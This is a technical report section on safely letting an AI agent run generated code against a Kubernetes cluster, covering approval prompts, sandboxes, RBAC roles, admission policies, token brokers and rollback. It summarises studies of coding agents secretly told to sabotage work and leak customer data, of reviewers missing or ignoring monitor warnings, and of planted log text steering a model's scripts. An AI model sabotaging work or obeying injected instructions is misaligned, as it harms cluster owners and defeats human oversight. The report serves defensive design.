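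In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's actions in office tasks. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file containing data the user had said not to share.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

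*Coding With "Enemy"* paired more than 100 developers with coding agents secretly instructed to sabotage the work. The developers spent five hours building an online shop in Python, while the agent tried to add code that sent customers' data to an outside address. RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* summarises the results.

| Source | What people had to catch | Caught |
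|---|---|---|
| Yan | An action beyond the task, described in plain language | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | An action that broke the user's restriction, with a conventional prompt | 45% |
| Anthropic | A dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 14% |
| RDEL | Malicious code in a Python application | 6% |

The studies differ too much to compare directly, but people did best when the prompt described the action in plain language and worst when they had to find the harm in code. KubeIntellect's users have to read Python, so the sabotage study may be the closest match. The developers in that study had to check a whole application, and a short script should be easier. But most of them had some background in security, while KubeIntellect is meant for people who may not know Kubernetes well.

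*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that many approval prompts show only a command. If the command starts a script, the user approves whatever the script contains without seeing it. KubeIntellect avoids this problem by showing the user the code.

### Tired reviewers and ignored warnings

People get worse at reviewing commands as approval prompts add up. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires this way and found that asking for approval of every action can be less safe than asking about fewer actions.

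Yan's results don't show the same benefit from fewer prompts. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions itself, so people saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They blocked 54% of the actions that went beyond the task, a slightly smaller share than the group that saw every prompt blocked. But the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for people to tire.

KubeIntellect's warnings could direct a tired user's attention to the dangerous part of a script, but people often overlook warnings. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks with agents that an attacker had manipulated. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. Technical professionals did no better than other participants in the two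 coding tasks.

The sabotage study also tested a second model that monitored the coding agent and warned the developer. According to RDEL, the monitor caught the sabotage, but developers ignored its warnings.

More specific information seems to help. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions approved | Median decision time |
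|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, and each version had only 20 reviewers. Even so, the results suggest that a prompt for the clean-up script should list the Deployments the script would delete at that moment. KubeIntellect's risk rules can't provide this list because they check only the code.

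### Why approval is still useful

Operator approval can catch a mistake that permissions allow. If an operator asks for a deletion in `shop-test` but the script targets `shop`, RBAC will allow it as long as the service account has permission in both namespaces. The name check and the import ban will also pass the script, because neither compares it with the request. The operator may notice the wrong namespace immediately.

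Yan's experiment supports this use of approval. People who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. A fixed list of dangerous functions would not have identified many of the unwanted actions, because they might have been reasonable for another user.

People may also be better at judging plans than commands. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans because of style or approach rather than safety. But an operator who doesn't read Python could object to a plan to delete every Deployment with no ready pods.

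A second model can do some of the checking. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in an experiment, and the testers caught only six that it missed. In the company's own use, it also stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 pods. However, Anthropic ran the experiment to support making the reviewer its default, and the testers had little reason to be careful because they were not working on their own systems. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

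The timing of approval also matters for tools that the agent saves. A user might approve the clean-up script when it matches only the two test Deployments, and KubeIntellect would then save it for reuse. Its documentation describes approval before a new script first runs, but not another approval when someone calls the saved tool. If a colleague uses it during the next database outage, it could delete `web` without anyone reviewing that deletion.

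## Limits on what running code can do

If the agent's service account can't delete Deployments, the saved clean-up tool can't delete `web` when a colleague calls it during a database outage. The API server rejects the request whether or not anyone has read the code.

A sandbox protects the machine that runs the script and the surrounding network, while RBAC and admission control protect the objects in the cluster. Even in a perfect sandbox, a script with an administrator's token can delete every Deployment, because deleting them takes only ordinary requests to the API server. A script with a read-only token can't delete anything through the API, but without a sandbox it might exploit a flaw in its node's operating system and take over other pods on that node.

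InfoQ's *Open-Source Agent Sandbox Enables Secure Deployment of AI Agents on Kubernetes* quotes the security engineer Yassine Bargach, who doubts that checking every input is better than being able to "run anything in a secure environment". Sandboxing works well for code that analyses a spreadsheet. But a Kubernetes script has to change something outside its sandbox, so it needs access to the API server, and isolation doesn't control which requests it sends there.

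### Isolating the script from its host

Ordinary containers on a node share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to get files, memory and network connections from the kernel. If the kernel has a flaw, a malicious script may be able to exploit it through a system call, break out of its container and read the Secrets of other pods on the node.

gVisor places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the node. It handles most system calls itself, so the script has much less contact with the real kernel. Kata Containers instead gives each pod a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which the processor's hardware separates from the node. Both add some overhead, and both could have flaws of their own.

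Red Hat (2026) demonstrates the difference with an attack in which prompt injection makes a model write harmful code. The code breaks out of a plain container and reaches the cluster's secrets, but it can't get out of a Kata virtual machine. Red Hat sells the virtual machine software and doesn't explain how the breakout works, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how difficult such an attack would be on a well-configured node.

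Red Hat also says that the virtual machine keeps the code away from other cluster resources, but this applies only to access through the node. If the pod had a token with permission to list Secrets, a script inside the virtual machine could request them from the API server just as easily.

A sandbox also needs outbound network rules, because isolation from the kernel doesn't stop a script from sending a password to an outside server. For an agent that manages a cluster, the safest rule allows connections only to the API server or a proxy in front of it.

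### The Agent Sandbox project

Agent Sandbox is an open-source project for creating and managing sandboxes on Kubernetes. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (November 2025) announced it as an official Kubernetes subproject. It has since reached version 1.0, though its API is still labeled beta (`v1beta1`). The installation instructions in Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* use version 1.0.2, and Google Cloud's use 1.0.6.

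The project adds a resource type called Sandbox, which describes a single pod with a stable name and, if needed, its own storage. A program can request a sandbox from a pool of pods that are already running. According to Kubernetes (2026), this avoids the delay of about a second from starting a new pod.

Agent Sandbox starts pods but, despite its name, relies on gVisor or Kata to isolate them. Red Hat warns that without one of these, the code still runs directly on the node's kernel. Installing Agent Sandbox alone therefore doesn't strengthen isolation.

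Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox on GKE* gives a stricter example for Google's managed Kubernetes service. The example uses gVisor, runs the code without administrator rights on the machine, limits its memory and gives the pod no service account token. The default network rules block private addresses and the metadata server that supplies cloud credentials, but allow access to the public internet.

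These defaults suit code that fetches packages or calls web services, but a cluster agent's scripts rarely need the internet and have to reach the API server, which often has a private address. A team that uses Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes scripts would have to change the network rules and decide how the scripts authenticate.

Google Cloud also recommends an admission policy that rejects sandboxes without the main protections, but administrators have to install it themselves. The policy can reject legitimate pods, such as those with networking software that needs extra privileges at start-up. Google Cloud suggests exempting those containers by name.

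### Why KubeIntellect's timeout may not stop a script

KubeIntellect's first version ran generated code inside its own process, with none of this isolation. It did limit each test run to 30 seconds, which KubeIntellect calls a "hard time-kill". But when the time is up, the program abandons the thread running the code rather than killing it, according to the same page.

A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same process and shares their memory. In simplified form, a time limit of this kind looks like this:

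```python
from concurrent.futures import ThreadPoolExecutor

pool = ThreadPoolExecutor(max_workers=1)
job = pool.submit(run_generated_code)
job.result(timeout=30)
```

The last line waits up to 30 seconds for a result. If none arrives, according to Python's *concurrent.futures*, it raises a `TimeoutError`, which ends the wait without stopping the call. The library's `cancel` function can't cancel a call that is already running. An older edition of Python's *threading* states that threads can't be "destroyed, stopped, suspended, resumed, or interrupted".

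Suppose a script deletes 71 Deployments and waits half a second after each one. After 30 seconds, when it has deleted about 60, KubeIntellect reports that the attempt failed, but the thread running it can go on to delete the rest. If the agent tries again, two copies of the script may run at once.

An abandoned thread can also keep the application from shutting down, because Python normally waits for such threads to finish before it exits. A script stuck in an endless loop would block a normal shutdown until something killed the whole process.

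Running the code in a separate process solves most of this, because the operating system can kill a process at any time. Python 3.14 added functions that kill all the workers in a process pool. Deleting a sandbox's pod has a similar effect.

Killing the script doesn't undo requests that the API server has already accepted. If the script has asked to delete a namespace, a Kubernetes controller continues deleting the namespace's contents after the script is gone. If the script is killed while a request is in transit, the agent needs to check the cluster to determine whether the server carried it out.

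### A small role for the shop

Suppose the shop's agent needs to report on Deployments, scale `web` and delete finished Jobs. The following Role allows these tasks and is written in YAML, the text format of most Kubernetes configuration.

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: shop-agent
  namespace: shop
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
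  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments/scale"]
  resourceNames: ["web"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
  resources: ["jobs"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "delete"]
```

An administrator assigns the Role to the agent's service account with a RoleBinding in `shop`. If the account has no other permissions, it can't read or change objects in any other namespace. The agent for `shop-test` gets its own account, so if a script running there targets `shop` by mistake, the Kubernetes API server rejects the request with status code 403.

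The Role allows `delete` on Jobs but omits `deletecollection`, so a script can't remove them all with one request. It can still delete them one at a time, including running Jobs, because RBAC can't check whether a Job has finished.

The team could also divide these permissions between two accounts. Scripts that investigate a problem would use an account with only `get` and `list`, and scripts that make changes would use the other account after approval. If text planted in a log leads the model to add a deletion to a diagnostic script, the API server will reject the deletion. However, the model could put the same deletion in a later script that has write access, so those scripts still need review.

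KubeIntellect's second version uses one service account for all its users. The application itself prevents read-only users from making changes. If the application missed a check, as mcp-server-kubernetes did, and an administrator had enabled the account's write permissions, the API server would accept a read-only user's change. Separate accounts would let the API server block the change even if the application missed it.

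### A policy for objects that must stay

RBAC can't protect some Deployments from deletion while allowing a script to delete any others, unless somebody lists the permitted names in advance. Admission control can, because it reads the object. This policy rejects the deletion of several kinds of object if they have the label `protected=true`:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
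metadata:
  name: keep-protected-objects
spec:
  matchConstraints:
    objectSelector:
      matchLabels:
        protected: "true"
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["", "apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["DELETE"]
      resources: ["namespaces", "persistentvolumeclaims",
                  "deployments", "statefulsets"]
  validations:
  - expression: "false"
    message: "This object is protected from deletion."
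```

The first half selects the requests that the policy covers, and the expression `false` rejects all of them. The policy takes effect once an administrator creates a binding for it. Suppose the administrator then labels the `shop` namespace, the `web` Deployment, and the database's StatefulSet and claim.

The table applies the Role and the policy separately to failures from earlier sections. The policy column assumes that the service account has broad permissions.

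| Failure | Role alone | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| The clean-up script deletes `web` during a database outage | Stopped | Stopped |
| A script meant for `shop-test` deletes the namespace `shop` | Stopped | Stopped |
| An empty selector deletes every Job in `shop` with one request | Stopped | Allowed |
| A planted log entry leads a script to change a login setting in `web` | Stopped | Allowed |
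| A new Job prints the database password | Stopped | Allowed |
| A loop deletes running Jobs one at a time | Allowed | Allowed |
| A script scales `web` to zero | Allowed | Allowed |

The Role stops more of these failures, but it also stops the agent from doing useful work such as removing abandoned Deployments. With the policy and a slightly broader Role, the agent could delete the two test Deployments but not `web`.

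A refusal doesn't make a badly written script safe. The script with the empty selector would still report success. The clean-up script would stop with an error when it reached `web`, perhaps after deleting one test Deployment but not the other.

The policy depends on its labels, so a script that can patch `web` could remove the label and then delete the Deployment. An account with `cluster-admin` could delete the policy itself. The small Role prevents both, because permission to change a Deployment's scale doesn't include permission to change its labels.

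Both the namespace and the objects inside it need the label. If only the database's claim had it, a script could still delete the namespace. The policy would protect the claim, but Kubernetes would remove the rest of the shop and leave the namespace stuck in the terminating state.

A second policy could reject requests to scale a deployment to zero replicas, as Podala Narasimha proposes. It would have to cover `deployments/scale` as well as `deployments`, because Kubernetes treats these as separate resources. A policy that named only `deployments` would not apply to the scaling request in the shop's script.

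### Keeping the credential outside the sandbox

A script that holds a token can copy it. Kubernetes can issue tokens that expire after ten minutes, and it can tie a token to a pod so that the token stops working soon after the pod is gone. But ten minutes is long enough for a harmful script to do damage, since deleting 71 Deployments may take only seconds.

A broker, a program outside the sandbox that holds the token, solves more of the problem. It receives the script's requests and forwards those it accepts to the API server. Cloudflare's design for JavaScript keeps its access token away from the generated code in the same way. Network rules must make the broker the script's only route out, and the sandbox's pod must not contain a token of its own.

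The broker can enforce limits that RBAC can't. For example, it could stop a script after three deletions, so a faulty loop over 71 Deployments would leave 68 in place. It could also refuse all further requests after a script reaches its time limit, which would protect the cluster even if an abandoned thread kept running.

The broker holds a token and processes requests from untrusted code, so a flaw in it could let a script do anything the broker's account is allowed to do. A script can also misuse any request the broker accepts, even though the script never sees the token.

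Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times, even if every token works only once, because each attempt gets a new token. In the earlier scaling example, an agent approved to add two pods could add four. The program that issues the tokens has to count how often each approval has led to an action.

### Dry runs on the live cluster

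In the Python client, adding `dry_run="All"` to a call makes it a dry run. The API server checks the token, permissions and admission policies as usual, validates the object, and returns the result without storing it. KubeIntellect advertises a dry-run comparison for the fixes it proposes.

A model may omit the parameter from one call out of five, and that call would change the cluster. A broker could prevent this by adding the parameter to every write during a test run. The clean-up script would then run to the end without deleting anything and list the Deployments that a real run would delete at that moment. An operator who saw `web` on the list could reject the script.

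A dry run shows less than a real test. Controllers act only on stored changes, so a dry run of a namespace deletion doesn't list the objects that would be deleted with the namespace. Scripts with several steps can also fail because of the dry run itself. If a script creates a ConfigMap and then reads it, the read returns a 404 because the dry run never stored the ConfigMap. The cluster can also change between the dry run and the real run.

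A dry run requires the same permissions as the real change, so the read-only account can't perform one. The agent needs write permissions for its tests and a broker that ensures nothing gets stored.

### KubeFence and rules for individual fields

*KubeFence* (Cesarano and Natella, 2025) describes a proxy that checks the individual fields of each API request. The proxy is designed for operators, which are programs that install and maintain one application on Kubernetes. An operator normally uses a small part of the API, and the proxy blocks the rest.

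KubeFence builds its rules from an operator's Helm chart. It replaces the chart's default settings with general types, such as "any whole number", and fixes security settings to safe values. It then generates enough versions of the configuration to cover every listed option and merges them into one set of permitted fields and values. Its proxy compares each request with this set, and the API server accepts connections only from the proxy.

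Cesarano and Natella tested five operators, including those for the database PostgreSQL and the web server Nginx. They took the operators' normal configurations and added 15 dangerous settings to each, such as a privileged container or access to the node's network. Eight of the settings came from known vulnerabilities and seven from common configuration mistakes.

| | RBAC | KubeFence |
|---|---|---|
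| Dangerous settings blocked, per operator | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Share of 4,882 API fields that it could block | 21% to 80% | 96% to 99% |
| Added time to deploy an application | None (baseline) | 27 to 85 milliseconds |

RBAC's score of zero was predictable because RBAC doesn't inspect the contents of a request. Admission policies do, and would have been a stronger baseline. KubeFence's perfect score is also not very surprising, because KubeFence blocks any setting the charts don't need, and they don't need the dangerous ones.

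The tests didn't include AI agents, deletions or attempts to read Secrets. KubeFence inspects the object in a request, so it offers little protection against a script that deletes `web`. A request to scale `web` to zero would probably pass too, since KubeFence generally allows any whole number of pods.

KubeFence could help with the Job that prints a password. Four of the five operators never create Jobs, so KubeFence would reject a Job from any of those four. But an operator's requests are predictable, whereas KubeIntellect's Code Generator is meant for requests that nobody anticipated. Cesarano and Natella acknowledge that strict rules can block unusual but legitimate work, and most of the work done by generated code would be unusual.

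### Whether roles are too coarse for agents

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM argue that "Role-based access control is insufficient for agent systems" because agents invent their actions as they go, under the influence of untrusted text. A role defines what an identity may do, so a role that permits a deletion the user asked for also permits the same deletion when it was prompted by text an attacker planted in a log.

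They recommend rules that also depend on context, such as who made the request, who owns the resource, how sensitive the data is and what the current task is. For the shop, such a rule might let the agent delete Jobs only during a clean-up that an operator requested. They also recommend operating-system limits that apply whatever the agent tries to do.

Eykholt and colleagues identify a real gap, and the table above shows two examples of it. But their argument rests on penetration tests of systems that ran code with excessive privileges and few network restrictions, so the tests don't show that a narrow role would have failed. The paper also discusses agents in general and doesn't test Kubernetes RBAC.

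A study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, shows how finer rules can lead to mistakes. OpenClaw has lists of permitted actions for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, and the rules for which list takes priority are complicated. Users can easily write a policy that permits more than they intended. An audit may not catch the mistake, because the policy is valid and only the user who wrote it knows what it was meant to permit.

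Context rules also need trustworthy information about the context. If that information comes from the model's output, a planted instruction can cause the model to label its current task a clean-up when it isn't. The information has to come from the program that received the user's request.

A role with few permissions is crude, but people can read it in a minute, and the API server enforces it regardless of why the script ran. For most teams, it makes sense to start with such a role and add a few policies to prevent losses they couldn't repair, such as the deletion of a database's PersistentVolumeClaim.

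### Agents that only read or only propose

A team can also give the agent read-only access to the cluster. The agent can then find the cause of a fault and suggest a fix, but a person has to carry it out. The agent can still leak whatever it reads. Its code still needs a sandbox, because a read-only token doesn't protect the node.

An agent that proposes changes through pull requests can do more. HelixML has worked this way since its CI system was deleted. Flux applies the agent's edits to the cluster only after a person accepts them.

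HelixML describes a 4 a.m. alert that the CI system's volume would be full within four days. The agent found the setting in Git, checked that the storage software could enlarge a volume while it was in use, and proposed raising the size from 8 to 20 GiB. It also warned that the installation package might not apply the new size and included a manual fallback. After a person accepted the change, the volume went from 91.5% full to 37% without a restart.

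One successful resize doesn't show how well the approach works on harder problems. But a pull request is easier to review than generated code because it contains the exact new configuration. The reviewer doesn't have to work out which objects a loop will select later.

| | Read-only agent | Pull-request agent | Agent with a small write role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the change | A person | Flux, after a person accepts it | The agent |
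| What the reviewer sees | A suggestion | The changed lines | A script or command, if the agent asks |
| Fix for a volume that fills in 20 minutes | Depends on a person | Probably too slow | Possible |
| Lasting record of the change | Only if the person keeps one | Git history | Audit log, if enabled |

HelixML acknowledges that the method requires a team to manage its cluster through Git and someone to review proposals promptly. It also acknowledges that the method is less useful for reading logs and inspecting pods, so a team may want to combine it with a read-only account.

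Accepting a pull request can also delete an object if the agent removed the object's file and Flux is set to delete objects that are missing from Git. Flux often has far broader permissions than the agent would have had. The policy for protected objects helps because it also applies to Flux.

Many repositories also run tests automatically on every pull request. If those tests have access to credentials, code in the pull request could use the credentials before anyone accepts the change.

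HelixML plans to accept changes to volume size without review once the agent has handled 50 resizes correctly. Limiting the rule to this one setting would keep the agent from deleting anything, but the rule would also need a maximum size, since an extra zero could turn 20 GiB into 200 GiB.

### Undoing an agent's changes

Git makes some changes easy to reverse, but not all. Reverting HelixML's commit wouldn't shrink the volume, because Kubernetes can enlarge a claim but can't shrink it.

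Undoing changes that bypass Git requires another method, such as the one used by Stratus, the agent in the SREGym benchmark that can undo failed repairs. But Stratus's repair rates reflect the performance of the whole agent, so they don't measure how reliably the undo step works.

Shah and Kathrotia point out that removing steps from an agent's conversation doesn't undo the requests it has sent. They review studies of two possible remedies. Saving copies of a system's state let an agent restore local files and processes. Queuing external actions and checking them before they ran reduced irreversible mistakes.

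Restoring the system may not reset the agent's own state. In one study, the server that ran the model kept cached data from an abandoned attempt, which changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. Without this step, an agent that had rolled back a bad repair could still act on the reasoning behind it.

Shah and Kathrotia's experiment used 240 runs, half of them with deliberate faults, to test whether detailed records could reveal what had gone wrong. The records were enough to identify the faulty step in 98% of the faulty runs. Knowing that step helps in deciding how far to roll back, but the experiment didn't test restoring a live cluster.

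A broker could apply both remedies to Kubernetes. Before forwarding a deletion, it could save the object's definition. That would be enough to recreate `web`, but not the data on a deleted disk. The broker would have to protect these copies, because the definition of a Secret contains the password.

The broker could also delay deletions. When a script tried to delete an idle Deployment, the broker could record its number of pods, scale it to zero and wait a week before deleting it. If the Deployment turned out to be `web`, the shop would still go offline, but an operator could bring it back with one scaling request.
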